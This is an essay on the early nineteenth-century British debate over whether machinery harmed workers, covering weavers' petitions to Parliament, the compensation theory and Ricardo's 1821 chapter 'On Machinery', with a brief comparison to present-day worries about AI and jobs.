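# The Nineteenth-Century Machinery Question and What It Tells Us About AI and Jobs

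## What was the machinery question?

The machinery question was a debate in early nineteenth-century Britain over whether machines harm the working class by reducing the demand for labour. It grew heated after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815 and became less urgent in the 1840s. *J. A. Hobson and the Machinery Question* (2015) notes that contemporaries often also asked how industry affected the whole of human life. But the debate centred on jobs and wages, the part economists still argue about.

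The historian Maxine Berg wrote the standard account, *The Machinery Question and the Making of Political Economy 1815–1848* (1980). In her summary of the book for the University of Warwick, she stresses that people at the time could not tell whether the first mechanised factories were the start of an inevitable economic revolution or only one course among several, which the country might still modify or refuse. A weaver who asked Parliament to restrain a machine could therefore reasonably believe the outcome was still open. According to Berg, the question divided opinion at every level of society.

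### Who asked it

Textile workers put the question to Parliament in petitions. In May 1823 an MP, Mr Attwood, presented one from the hand weavers of Stockport, near Manchester. According to the summary in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the weavers complained of very low wages, asked the House to fix a minimum, and blamed improved machinery for taking work away from hand weavers. Attwood did not endorse their remedies, but he thought their request for compensation raised a hard question. Nobody, including the petitioners, denied that machines made the community richer, but he thought that repeating this was no answer to men who had lost their living.

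The complaints went on for two decades. When Manchester cotton weavers petitioned Parliament, Hansard records that Mr Huskisson sympathised but saw no immediate means of relief. Mr Maxwell had once favoured a tax on the machines that competed most directly with labour, but now preferred to cut the taxes that labourers paid. Hansard also records his request in 1834 for an inquiry into the distress of 500,000 handloom weavers. In 1845 the *Northern Star*, a radical newspaper now in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, reported two more petitions. About 3,300 silk weavers around Middleton in Lancashire listed "unrestricted" machinery among the causes of their suffering, and the sawyers of Rochdale wanted a tax on steam saw-mills.

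Parliament usually sympathised with the workers but protected the machines. In an 1827 report, extracted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, the Select Committee on Emigration accepted that every labour-saving invention brings disaster to some part of the community, but held that a commercial country should still protect such inventions. It proposed helping weavers emigrate. A manufacturers' relief committee offered £25,000 on condition that others contributed £50,000. At roughly £60 a family, the total would have settled just over 1,200 families in the North American colonies.

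Political economists, as economists then called themselves, supplied the terms of the argument but disagreed on the answer. Reviewing Berg's book in the London Review of Books in 1980, Peter Clarke described some of the competing views. Harriet Martineau, who popularised economics for a wide public, told her readers in 1832 that all saving of labour was good. Thomas Hodgskin, who wrote from the workers' side, blamed poverty on social institutions rather than nature. *Blackwood's*, a Tory magazine, called labour-saving machinery "a mighty evil" wherever it reduced employment.

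After the Swing riots of 1830, in which crowds in southern England broke farm machinery, the publisher Charles Knight responded with *The Results of Machinery*, a book for working people. It had sold 50,000 copies by 1845, according to History of Information's *In Response to the Swing Riots*. Knight attributed workers' hostility to machines to a lack of knowledge. An article in the *Dublin Penny Journal*, reproduced by Library Ireland as *Machinery in Ireland*, praised the book but attributed the hostility to an instinct for self-preservation, which lectures on the advantages of machinery were unlikely to remove.

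Opinion on machinery cut across the divide between masters and workers. *Progress and Providence in Early Nineteenth Century Political Economy* (Berg, 1989) describes a divided middle class. Many well-placed evangelicals, including followers of the Scottish clergyman Thomas Chalmers, cared more about the moral discipline of the market than about growth. Provincial reformers, meanwhile, backed the Mechanics' Institutes, local bodies that taught workers science and a political economy favourable to machines. Even working-class radicals, in Berg's account, generally approved of scientific and technical progress. The dispute was often over who would own the machines and who would bear the losses from the change.

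### The setting

Spinning, which turns raw cotton into yarn, was mechanised first. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of 1780, and 300 hours with the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Weaving was still done by hand, mostly at home, and it boomed as cheap yarn became plentiful. Power looms spread a generation later, during the 1810s, and this time the displaced workers had no comparable trade to move into. Steam engines, already used in the mills, also powered railways from the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new kinds of work became widespread after about 1850, by which time the debate had cooled.

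The workers affected had little power over any of this. Fewer than one adult man in ten could vote before 1832, and in the early stages of industrialisation workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. This helps to explain why so many of their views survive in petitions. Other ways of being heard were dangerous. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them from the weaving districts, gathered in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

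### Three different claims

The machinery question was a debate about three claims. The broadest was that machines leave the whole economy permanently short of jobs. This is the permanent form of technological unemployment, which arises when employers save labour faster than anyone finds new uses for it. The second was that machines lower wages generally, which could happen even if everyone who wanted work had it. The narrowest was that machines ruin particular groups, such as the hand weavers of Stockport, whatever their effect on everyone else.

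Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because handloom weavers could starve while total employment grew, and wages could fall during full employment. To show that machines ruined a group of workers, a historian needs that group's earnings and later occupations. Showing that machines lowered wages generally requires data on wages and prices across many trades. Showing that they caused a permanent shortage of jobs requires employment records long enough to distinguish it from temporary slumps.

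The 1823 debate on the Stockport petition shows how easily people confused the claims. The petitioners spoke for hand weavers. Mr Philips answered them by citing the wages of people who worked with machines, which he said were the highest in the trade, but those wages did not help anyone still working at a handloom. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day and by then an MP, thought that machinery put more labour on the market without a matching rise in demand. When Philips repeated his point about wages, Ricardo explained that his proposition concerned not "one particular manufacture, but … the working classes generally". He had come to this view only recently, and he still opposed any law against machines.

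Nassau Senior, an economist who advised governments and ran the royal commission on the handloom weavers, treated machinery's effect on general wages and its effect on a particular trade as separate questions. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), he argued that machinery could lower the general rate of wages only if building the machine drew labour away from making the goods that workers consume, or if the machine itself used up more of those goods than it produced. He was still pessimistic about the weavers, concluding that there were too many of them for the demand for their labour and that their earnings would not rise until that imbalance was removed.

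The claims can still be causally linked. Displaced workers who crowd into other trades may lower wages there, so the ruin of one group becomes a wider problem. How far this happens depends on how much room those trades have for more workers. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration thought that most ordinary occupations already had enough workers, and that this made the weavers' case worse than usual for such changes.

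### The economists' terms

One recurring idea in the argument is the distinction between fixed and circulating capital. Fixed capital is machines and buildings, which last, while circulating capital is used up within the year, mostly in paying workers. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo contrasts a brewer, whose money is largely in durable buildings and equipment, with a shoemaker, whose money goes mostly on wages. He treats the difference as one of degree, since the wheat a farmer sows is tied up for a year and is comparatively fixed beside the wheat a baker turns into bread and sells within the week. The distinction mattered because an employer who buys a machine may be moving money out of wages.

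Gross produce is total output, and net produce is what remains for profit and rent after workers and other costs are paid. In the chapter on machinery that he added to the book in 1821, Ricardo imagines a capitalist who is both a farmer and a manufacturer of necessaries, with £7,000 in fixed capital and £13,000 to support labour. In a year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which is the gross produce. Of this, £13,000 replaces what he spent on wages, and the remaining £2,000 is the net produce, a 10 per cent profit on his £20,000 of capital. He has reason to care about the £2,000, but his workers live on the £13,000, so anything that raised his profit and reduced the amount spent on wages would set their interests against his.

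That £13,000 also illustrates the wages fund, the stock of food and other goods that classical economists thought was available to support labourers during the year. If the fund is fixed, the average wage is the fund divided by the number of workers. When £13,000 has to support 500 people, the average is £26. If twenty more people look for work, it drops to £25. By this reasoning, wages could rise if the fund grew or the number of labourers fell. Ricardo urged the second course on the Commons in 1823, saying that workers could improve their situation by "a little forethought, a little prudence". According to Berg, Chalmers went further and regarded the fund as a form of providence that taught the poor to behave.

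The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The phrase is modern, but Ricardo was already using the idea. He opens the preface to the *Principles* by dividing the produce of the earth among landowners, owners of capital and labourers, in proportions that change as society develops. On his imaginary farm, the labour share is £13,000 out of £15,000, or about 87 per cent. This share can fall without workers becoming poorer. If output later rose to £20,000 and wages to £14,000, with prices unchanged, the workers would be £1,000 better off, but their share would fall to 70 per cent.

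Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent, and it largely determines how many jobs survive in a trade that mechanises. Ricardo supposes that improved machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but the public wants only twice as many. Half the stocking makers must then find other work. If labour is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, the price falls to a quarter of its old level, and a doubling of sales implies an elasticity of one half. More generally, if output per worker rises by a factor *a* and the elasticity is a constant *e*, employment in the trade changes by a factor of *a* raised to the power *e* − 1. In Ricardo's example, an elasticity of one would leave employment unchanged, and an elasticity of one and a half would double it.

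Knight's favourite example was his own book, for which his figures imply an elasticity of exactly one. The printed book cost a shilling. He reckoned that a handwritten copy would have cost £2, forty times as much, and that at most 250 copies would have sold instead of 10,000. Buyers would have spent £500 in either case. On his figures, hand copying would have employed 250 writers for a week, while printing employed about twenty people, so the copyists' work almost disappeared. Knight looked for the compensating jobs among bookbinders and the makers of paper and ink, who had forty times as much to do. But he also praised the machine that now made the paper, which rather weakens his point, because these trades can make up for lost jobs only as long as they need many workers themselves.

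### Why the question has returned

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The old fear of a permanent shortage of jobs has returned with them, and people on both sides of the forecasting argument cite the Industrial Revolution. The long run favours the optimists. Schneider and Vipond (2023) acknowledge in *The Past and Future of Work* that the economy has created more jobs than it has lost over two centuries. But the two historians also complain that the debate relies on simplistic and overly rosy histories of the period, though they think it may be the only precedent of the right size. Pessimists cite the handloom weavers, as Acemoglu and Johnson do. The two camps often don't contradict each other, because particular groups can suffer even if there is no permanent shortage of jobs.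 Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, doubts that precedent will hold at all for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level cognitive abilities. The power loom could only weave, but such a system, he argues in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, could perform any cognitive task and might leave few economic roles that only people can fill.

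## Why did most economists expect displaced workers to find new work?

Most economists of the period believed that a machine which saved labour would also create new demand for labour. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour", a line Acemoglu and Johnson describe as much quoted. Two years later, after changing his mind, he set out his earlier reasoning. The first manufacturer to use a machine makes large profits until competition drives the price down to the new cost of production. Landlords, capitalists and workers then all gain because they can buy the product for less. Workers keep their old money wages because employers still have as much capital to hire them with, even if they hire them to make something else. The only harm he had seen was the trouble of moving from one trade to another.

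Historians call this the compensation theory. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, traces the name to Karl Marx, who attacked the theory. Ishii finds its fullest classical version in McCulloch, a Scottish economist who corresponded with Ricardo. The theory combines at least six mechanisms, and one can accept some of them and doubt the rest.

### More sales of the same product

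In the simplest mechanism, machines cut a trade's costs, competition cuts its prices, and customers buy so much more that the trade itself needs more workers than before. The French economist Say gave the example of printing in *A Treatise on Political Economy*. He reckoned that one printer did the work of 200 copyists, so 199 of every 200 copyists lost their work. Yet he wrote that there were soon more printers than there had ever been copyists. He thought the book trade probably employed a hundred times as many people as before, counting type-founders, paper-makers, bookbinders and booksellers.

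Whether a trade grows like this depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If output per worker rises by a factor of *a* and the price falls in proportion, sales rise by a factor of *a* to the power *e*. But each worker makes *a* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of *a* to the power (*e* − 1). The trade gains jobs only if *e* is above one, and in Ricardo's stocking trade it was one half.

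McCulloch supposed a bigger change, in which a tenth of the labour and capital could make the same quantity of cotton goods and the price fell by nine-tenths. With an elasticity of 1.2, sales would rise almost sixteenfold and the trade would employ 58 per cent more people. With an elasticity of 0.8, sales would still rise more than sixfold, but 37 per cent of the jobs would go. McCulloch was sure that demand for cotton goods was elastic enough to avoid job losses. He expected a large fall in price to bring in many new customers, because most people in any country live by their labour and can afford few comforts.

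Economists had good evidence that output grew after machines were introduced, but weaker evidence about jobs. Senior thought that cotton and printing each employed about ten times as many people as they would have without spinning jennies and type, and he called this the usual result of machinery. He also reported that the cotton cloth made for home consumption rose from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, after the power loom came into use. This 76 per cent increase would have prevented a fall in the number of weavers only if output per weaver rose by no more than that, and Senior gives no figure for output per weaver. Population and incomes were also growing, which would have raised sales even at the old price.

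Growth in a trade also does not show that the people who lost their work got the new jobs. Say wrote that most of the hand spinners who destroyed spinning jennies in Normandy in 1789 eventually found work in the new establishments, but he did not report how many did or how long it took.

### Savings and capital move elsewhere

McCulloch insisted that displaced workers would find new work even if the mechanised trade did not grow. If the price of cotton fell to a tenth and nobody wanted more of it, nine-tenths of the cotton workers would lose their jobs, but a customer who used to spend £10 on cotton would spend £1 and have £9 left for other things. He was certain that the £9 would be used, because people can have enough of one product but never of everything. Ricardo had relied on Adam Smith for the same idea. Smith held that the size of the stomach limits the desire for food, but that nothing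 seems to limit the desire for clothes, buildings and furniture.

In *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*, Say used figures to compare the yearly cost of having twenty men pound grain by hand, as the ancients did, with the cost of producing the same flour in a windmill.

| Yearly cost in francs | By hand | Windmill |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Equipment | 1,000 | 2,000 |
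| Master's earnings | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 16,000 | 6,000 |

Nineteen men lose their work, and the wage bill falls by 11,000 francs. Flour buyers save 10,000 francs of that, and the mill's owner gains the other 1,000. Total spending power is unchanged, but the number of men it re-employs depends on what its new owners buy. If wages make up three-quarters of the cost of those purchases, as they did for hand-pounded flour, the buyers' 10,000 francs pays 7,500 francs in wages, enough to hire twelve or thirteen men at the old rate of 600 francs a year. Work for the others depends on whether the people who receive the remaining money spend it on labour too. Say was confident that all nineteen could find work, because once rehired they would spend their wages and so help to provide a market for the extra goods they made.

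Employers also had money to redirect. Ricardo had assumed that the capital that once paid the discharged stocking makers still existed and that its owners would want to profit from it. Malthus objected in *Principles of Political Economy* that part of any capital is tied up in equipment that cannot be used in a new trade, so moving capital usually involves a considerable loss. McCulloch replied that employers hire workers only with circulating capital. A manufacturer with a hundred steam engines and £50,000 for wages, he argued, employs no more people than one with £50,000 and no engines, so scrapping old machinery hurts its owner but not the workers.

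That reply works only if the £50,000 stays in wages, a difficulty McCulloch had once seen himself. In 1820, as Ishii shows, he wrote that money put into a machine always displaces a considerably larger sum of circulating capital, and that the first effect is to lower wages. He expected wages to rise later, as capital accumulated. Ricardo, who was still an optimist, disputed even the first effect in a letter to him in March 1820, but by the middle of 1821 the two men had switched positions.

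### Lower wages

Ricardo described another mechanism in his letter of 1820. Suppose one manufacturer installs a steam engine because it is slightly cheaper than hiring people. If the workers he dismisses compete for other jobs and push wages down, the next manufacturer will find people cheaper than an engine and hire them instead. Ricardo expected both employment and wages to recover in this way.

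This argument addresses the fear of permanent unemployment, but it leaves the fear about pay partly justified, since it works only once wages have dropped. It also depends on the machine being only slightly cheaper than the workers. Workers can compete with an engine that saves 2 per cent by taking a small pay cut, but they could not live on the wage needed to compete with a machine that let one man do the work of sixty.

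### Senior's corkscrews

Senior had seen such a machine in Birmingham, a small screw for making corkscrews. With it, one man could cut as many spiral grooves as sixty men using the older tools. Sales would have had to rise sixtyfold to keep everyone in the trade, and Senior accepted that people do not need that many corkscrews. He thought that some of the makers must have lost their work and that wages in the trade had probably fallen.

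Senior still denied that wages in general had fallen. He argued that the wages fund and the number of workers were unchanged, so if wages fell in one trade, they had to rise in another. The money for that rise came from people who had paid a little less for their corkscrews. If the machine had made something workers bought, they would have been better off, because the same wages would have bought more of it. Senior thought corkscrews were about the least favourable example possible, since in most trades sales grew enough to require more workers.

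The example assumes that the wages fund does not change. This is plausible for corkscrews, because workers do not live on them, and making a small tool takes few people away from producing food and clothing. Senior treated cases in which machinery reduces the fund as exceptions.

It also assumes that the corkscrew makers can change trades. Suppose 1,000 workers share a fund of £26,000, or £26 each, and 59 of them lose their places. If all 59 find other work, the average stays at £26. If none do, the other 941 share the whole fund and get about £27.60 each, while the 59 get nothing, but the average over all 1,000 is still £26. Senior's rule about general wages holds whether or not the displaced men work again, so it is a poor guide to what happened to them.

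McCulloch thought changing trades was seldom a serious hardship. He wrote that a cotton weaver could easily weave wool or linen, and that someone who made carts or ploughs could soon learn to build a threshing machine. Both examples involve moving to a neighbouring trade, which doesn't help if machines take over the work there too.

### Building machines and inventing new trades

Making machines creates work. Say pointed out that a city that replaces its water-carriers with pipes gives work to carpenters, masons, smiths and pavers. McCulloch tried to show that this work could absorb nearly everyone displaced. In his example, a £20,000 machine that lasts one year replaces £21,000 of wages. The manufacturer has to buy a new machine every year, so twenty out of every twenty-one displaced workers can move into machine-making. Customers save the other £1,000, and spending it employs the remaining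 one in twenty-one.

Few machines wear out in a year, so McCulloch also tried one that lasts ten. He calculated that, with profits at 10 per cent, the yearly output would have to sell for only £3,254 instead of £22,000, with £2,000 as profit and £1,254 set aside to replace the machine. The price falls to about a seventh, and customers can spend the difference on other things. But this example no longer addresses the case he had set out to refute, in which a machine makes cotton only 5 per cent cheaper and displaces almost everyone. His argument also now relies mainly on what customers save on cotton, because there is much less machine-building each year.

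The English economist J. A. Hobson later explained why building machines cannot by itself create enough work for everyone the machines displace. If output stays the same and all workers earn the same rate of pay, then making, maintaining and working the machines must take less labour than they displace, or the manufacturer would save nothing by using them. Employment can therefore recover fully only if more of something is produced.

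Some of that extra production would be in trades that did not yet exist. Say imagined Pliny and Archimedes visiting a modern city and marvelling at its large mirrors, watches and iron bridges. He doubted they would believe that thirty thousand men across Europe worked every night printing newspapers. He thought the mill had closed one occupation to his nineteen men but opened or enlarged a hundred others. In the *Treatise* he credited the plough with making it possible for people to do work other than farming. This history is persuasive over centuries, but it is less help in predicting when a new trade will appear or whether it will employ people who used to pound grain.

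Say thought workers would usually have time to adjust because machines were expensive and manufacturers were cautious. A new cloth-shearing machine cost 25,000 to 30,000 francs at first, and many owners either could not afford it or waited for proof that it worked. He argued that this delay prevented nearly all the harm.

### Could demand fall short?

The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard Simonde de Sismondi thought that demand would often fail to keep up. In his main example, from *Political Economy*, 100,000 women each knit a hundred pairs of stockings a year, which sell at 5 shillings a pair. Once materials are paid for, £2 million is left for wages, or £20 for each woman. Then 1,000 workers using stocking frames make the same ten million pairs. The price falls by only 10 per cent, partly because the machinery is expensive and partly because a manufacturer needs only to undercut his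 rivals slightly.

Buyers therefore save £250,000, enough to support 12,500 of the dismissed knitters if all of it were spent on wages. Sismondi doubted that even this would happen. He expected people used to paying 5 shillings to keep paying it and wear slightly finer stockings. That would employ another hundred stocking makers, and building and repairing the frames would employ a hundred more, leaving 1,200 people employed instead of 100,000. The dismissed knitters would also stop buying other people's goods.

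Say replied by checking the costs. A version of Sismondi's example in francs allowed 30 million a year for interest on fixed capital and the manufacturers' profit. At 15 per cent, that implied a capital of 200 million francs for 1,200 workers. But a good frame cost 600 francs. A thousand frames, with workshops and other tools, would cost 1.2 million francs, so interest and profit would be 180,000 francs a year. On Say's figures, the stockings would cost about 12 million francs to make instead of 50 million. He admitted that the real saving would be smaller, because Sismondi had exaggerated how much a frame could do. But Sismondi's result requires manufacturers to keep charging several times their costs without anyone undercutting them. His objection has much more force where a patent or a monopoly lets them do so.

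Sismondi also argued that the effect of an invention depended on when it arrived. He thought the original stocking frame had done no harm because new countries and poorer customers were starting to buy stockings. But once the whole civilised world was a single market and everyone already had stockings, he argued, another invention like it would be a national misfortune. This forecast left out the possibility that people would want new things.

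Malthus agreed that cotton machinery had increased employment and pointed to the growth of Manchester and Glasgow. But he thought this depended on finding larger markets, especially abroad. If Britain could make all its home products with a third of the labour and had no new foreign markets, people might work less. A peasant who would work longer hours for tea or tobacco "might prefer indolence to a new coat". Malthus also feared that cheaper goods would lead people to save more rather than spend more. McCulloch counted the same saving as a benefit, because it would become new capital. Even so, Malthus saw "little reason to apprehend any permanent evil from the increase of machinery".

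McCulloch did not mind if people chose to work less. If every shoemaker could make two pairs of shoes a day instead of one, he expected them to take some of the gain as time for instruction and amusement. But the shoemakers in his example own the shoes they make. A hired worker does not own the extra output from a machine, and if the employer dismisses half the staff, all the added leisure goes to the dismissed workers, who lose their income.

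### What Say's law could prove

The optimists' general answer was what economists now call Say's law. People sell to buy, so producing goods for sale also creates the means to buy other goods. As Say told an imaginary merchant who complained that money was scarce, "it is products that you want, and not money". McCulloch concluded that there could be too much cotton but never too much of everything. If cotton did not sell, its makers had misjudged what other people wanted and would soon produce something else. Sismondi replied by pointing to the Leipzig book fair, in a passage quoted by the Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg. Booksellers could exchange their whole stock with one another, but they had not really sold a book until a reader gave something up for it.

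Part of the optimists' case is arithmetic. Buyers who save money on flour must spend it on something else, lend it or keep it. A fund shared among workers always equals the average wage multiplied by their number, which is why Senior could call his main proposition "nearly self-evident". The rest of the case depends on empirical questions whose answers can differ between trades and decades: whether people who save money will lend it promptly to someone who spends it, how far competition cuts prices, how much labour the new purchases require, and how quickly a weaver can change occupation.

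Say conceded some of this in his third letter to Malthus, where he admitted that he had been assuming unlimited freedom to produce, which nature and the defects of society limit in practice. McCulloch's own history of the sugar trade gives reason to doubt that producers correct their mistakes quickly. After the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue cut off French supplies, planters elsewhere expanded too far, and the price of sugar fell from 66 shillings a hundredweight in 1798 to 34 in 1806. In 1830 McCulloch reported that the planters had been in difficulties almost ever since, though he partly blamed the government for propping up demand. An adjustment that takes more than twenty years can last for most of a worker's career.

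Modern economists still disagree about these assumptions. Ishii notes that neoclassical critics of Ricardo shared McCulloch's belief that competition leads to the largest possible output. Ishii also cites Paul Samuelson's description of the machinery question as a "Rorschach blot", in which economists see their own view of how markets work.

Say wrote in the *Treatise* that even if machines replaced human labour altogether, the population would not shrink, because there would be just as many products as before. He did not explain how people without wages would buy them. He also assumed that a machine never reduces total output, since "if it did, it would be absurd to adopt it". Ricardo gave up this assumption in 1821.

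## Why did Ricardo change his mind?

Ricardo told Parliament in December 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. He was speaking in a debate on Robert Owen's plan to settle the poor in cooperative villages, where they would farm with spades instead of ploughs. According to Hansard, Ricardo objected that Owen was an enemy of machinery who only wanted machinery of a different kind, "human arms". Seventeen months later, the third edition of the *Principles* went on sale with a new chapter, "On Machinery". Ricardo now held that the workers' opinion that machines often harmed them was "conformable to the correct principles of political economy", and not the result of prejudice or error.

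Ricardo had little to retract in print. Piero Sraffa, who edited his collected works, found only one published statement of the old view, a passing remark that improved machinery tends to raise real wages. But Ricardo felt he had supported the doctrine in other ways. Sraffa suggests in his *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* that Ricardo was thinking of the 1819 speech.

Ricardo traced his mistake to his assumption that whenever a country's net income rose, its gross income rose too. If the two can move in opposite directions, an invention can make owners richer while leaving less to support workers.

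### Barton's objection

John Barton, a Quaker from Chichester, had put a similar case to Ricardo in the spring of 1817, soon after the first edition appeared. Barton argued that if a man spends £1,000 on hiring workers to make cloth, £1,100 worth of cloth reaches the market. If he spends it on a steam engine instead, only £100 worth does, although he earns the same 10 per cent either way.

Ricardo replied in May that Barton had forgotten what the workers consume. They use up £1,000 worth of goods in a year, so society gains £100 in both cases. He granted that capital invested in machinery gives "less permanent employment to labour", and that the country would produce £1,000 less with the engine. But he saw no loss, because people would consume £1,000 less too. He also thought the example imaginary, because people still have to run steam engines, fetch their coal and repair them.

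Much of the 1821 argument is already in this letter, but in 1817 Ricardo judged the engine by its effect on net income, which was the same £100. Elsewhere in the *Principles* he criticised Adam Smith for constantly praising a large gross income over a large net one. He left the workers who would have lived on the missing £1,000 out of his calculation, but in 1821 he asked what would happen to them.

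Barton published a pamphlet later in 1817. In the passages Marx quotes in *Theories of Surplus Value*, Barton argued that the demand for labour depends on circulating capital, and that fixed capital takes a growing share as industry advances. He estimated that a piece of British muslin took at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar piece of Indian muslin. He added that a country might even put all its yearly savings into machines without creating any new demand for labour. Ricardo praised the pamphlet in a footnote to the 1821 chapter but rejected this last possibility. He thought that more capital always increased the demand for labour, though proportionally less and less.

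Because of this resemblance, several economists, including Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter, have linked the new chapter with Barton. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that Barton changed Ricardo's mind, since Ricardo had already heard his argument and rejected it. They think events are a more likely cause.

### The weavers' distress

The events Acemoglu and Johnson have in mind are the collapse of handloom weavers' earnings and the protests that led up to Peterloo. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its Select Committee on the Poor Laws, where he would have heard much about workers who could not live on their pay. In his first speech, that March, he called inadequate wages one of two great evils that needed a remedy. Acemoglu and Johnson add that power looms were spreading faster just as he was rethinking his position. They admit that nobody has found a particular moment when he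 changed his mind.

The dates make this explanation harder to accept. Hansard's *Mr David Ricardo* lists two speeches he gave on the misuse of the poor rates and one on a bill about framework knitters, all in the spring of 1819. Peterloo followed in August. Yet he defended machinery in the Commons that December, and in March 1820 he was still telling McCulloch that it never reduced the demand for labour. According to Sraffa, he had apparently not changed his view by 29 November 1820. The first sign of the change is in Malthus's letter to Sismondi of 12 March 1821. So if the weavers persuaded him, it was at least a year after he learned of their distress. He does not mention them in the chapter. The only recent event he discusses there is the end of the war, which left discharged soldiers and sailors competing for work and lowering wages.

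Ricardo encountered Barton's argument again twice in 1820. In January, McCulloch endorsed it in an article that was nominally a review of Barton's pamphlet. Malthus then quoted Barton in his own *Principles*, but argued that the distinction between fixed and circulating capital did not matter for a whole nation. Ricardo disagreed in one of the notes he wrote on Malthus's book that autumn. He argued that a capitalist could be indifferent to the form his capital took, but that it was "of the greatest importance" to people who lived on wages, because their support came from gross revenue. Sraffa regards this note as a transition between Ricardo's old view and his new one.

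A third candidate is J. L. Mallet, who recorded in his diary that he had raised an objection to the usual view of machinery at a dinner in Ricardo's house in about 1820. Ricardo disagreed at the time, but later told Mallet that the objection had led him to reconsider and write the chapter. This is the only known account of Ricardo's own explanation, but it is second-hand, and Mallet wrote it down after Ricardo's death and gave himself the credit.

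All of this evidence is circumstantial. The timing and content of the notes suggest that Barton's reasoning reached Ricardo through McCulloch and Malthus and changed his mind. Two years of hearing about poverty may have made him more receptive to that reasoning, but no surviving document connects the weavers to the chapter.

### The example, year by year

Ricardo's argument rests mainly on the example of the capitalist described earlier, who has £7,000 in fixed capital and £13,000 for wages. One year the capitalist has half his workers build a machine while the other half keep producing food and necessaries.

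| Pounds | Ordinary year | Machine being built | Machine in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid during the year | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Value of new machine | 0 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Profit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Left to pay wages next year | 13,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Total capital at end of year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Nobody loses work while the machine is being built. All the workers receive their usual wages and buy the usual food. But half of them spend the year building the machine instead of producing food and other goods, so at the end of the year the capitalist has £7,500 worth of these goods instead of £15,000. He takes his £2,000 profit, and only £5,500 remains to support workers in the following year.

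He is no poorer, because his old fixed capital, the new machine and the remaining goods are together worth £20,000, as before. But the fund for wages has fallen by 58 per cent. If it used to support 500 people at £26 each, it can now support about 212 at that wage. The other 288 are what Ricardo called "redundant".

The loss continues because the machine, with fewer workers, produces only £7,500 worth of goods a year. That is enough to replace the £5,500 and pay the profit, so the capitalist has no reason to care that total output has halved. In this example, the employer has put the money that once employed the dismissed workers into a machine, whereas the optimists had assumed it was still available to employ them elsewhere.

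### Why would anyone build the machine?

In the example, the capitalist earns £2,000 whether or not he builds the machine, so he has no obvious reason to build it. Ricardo answered in the chapter that cheaper goods would let the same £2,000 buy more. He gave a better answer in a letter to McCulloch in June 1821. In the letter's example, a manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth, worth £2 a yard, and pays out 9,000 yards' worth to labour. The 1,000 yards he keeps are worth £2,000. With machinery and the same amount of capital, he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them. Even if the price falls to £1 10s., his share is worth £2,250.

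Ricardo had now described a machine that cuts output by 70 per cent, lowers the price by a quarter and raises profit by an eighth. The manufacturer gains because he keeps half of 3,000 yards instead of a tenth of 10,000. The other 1,500 yards have to cover both wages and the upkeep of the machine, so labour gets at most £2,250, down from £18,000.

In *Ricardo on Machinery* (2016), Giuseppe Freni and Neri Salvadori work out what else must be true for the original example to hold exactly. They assume that the machine works only on land of middling quality. The first farmer to consider it sees that he could earn a little more than 10 per cent at current prices, so he builds it. Competition for that kind of land then raises its rent until the landlord has all the extra gain. The farmer's profit returns to 10 per cent, the rate set by the worst land in use, where nothing has changed.

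These conditions are demanding, but Freni and Salvadori argue that most of them serve to isolate the effect and do not imply that it is rare. Their analysis shows that Ricardo's reasoning is consistent, but does not establish how often such machines appear.

### Ricardo's own limits

Ricardo wanted to prove only that machinery might reduce gross produce, or total output, and that workers would suffer whenever it did. This was a narrower claim than some of his readers feared. If a machine produced enough to keep total output from falling, he expected every class to benefit. Workers would gain from lower prices, from the new capital that richer owners saved, and from greater demand for servants.

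He also thought later saving could undo the harm. Cheaper goods make it easier for a capitalist to save part of his profit, and as his capital grows he hires more people. Ricardo expected these yearly savings to "soon create a fund, much greater than the gross revenue, originally lost".

Ricardo's third qualification weakens the example most. He had supposed a sudden invention "to elucidate the principle", but real inventions came gradually. They mostly affected where new savings went and seldom drew capital out of wages employers were already paying. Existing workers then keep their jobs, and the harm is that demand for labour grows more slowly than capital. Ricardo expected this to continue. As population grew, more expensive food would push up wages but not the price of machines, so employers would put a growing share of their capital into machines.

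Ricardo still opposed discouraging the use of machines. If Britain did so, he argued, capital would go abroad, where it would employ no British workers. British exports would also suffer, since the country might have to exchange goods that took two days' labour for foreign goods that took one. So a worker could be right that he had lost his living to a machine and still be worse off if Parliament banned it.

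Ricardo also thought that the demand for labour depended on how the owners spent their income. A landlord who spends £10,000 on furniture pays for the labour of making it. If he spends the same sum on food and clothing for servants, Ricardo argued, he pays for the labour of making those goods and employs the servants as well. Senior replied that this counts the same income twice, because a landlord who feeds his footmen is only buying what they would have bought for themselves with money wages, and turning a craftsman into a footman adds nothing to the stock of goods for workers. A weaker version of Ricardo's point still holds, because some purchases require more labour than others. Freni and Salvadori calculate that if landlords spent their extra rent on something made by labour alone, that rent would have to reach £8,250 a year, more than four times the capitalist's profit, to re-employ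 everyone the machine displaced.

### McCulloch's protest

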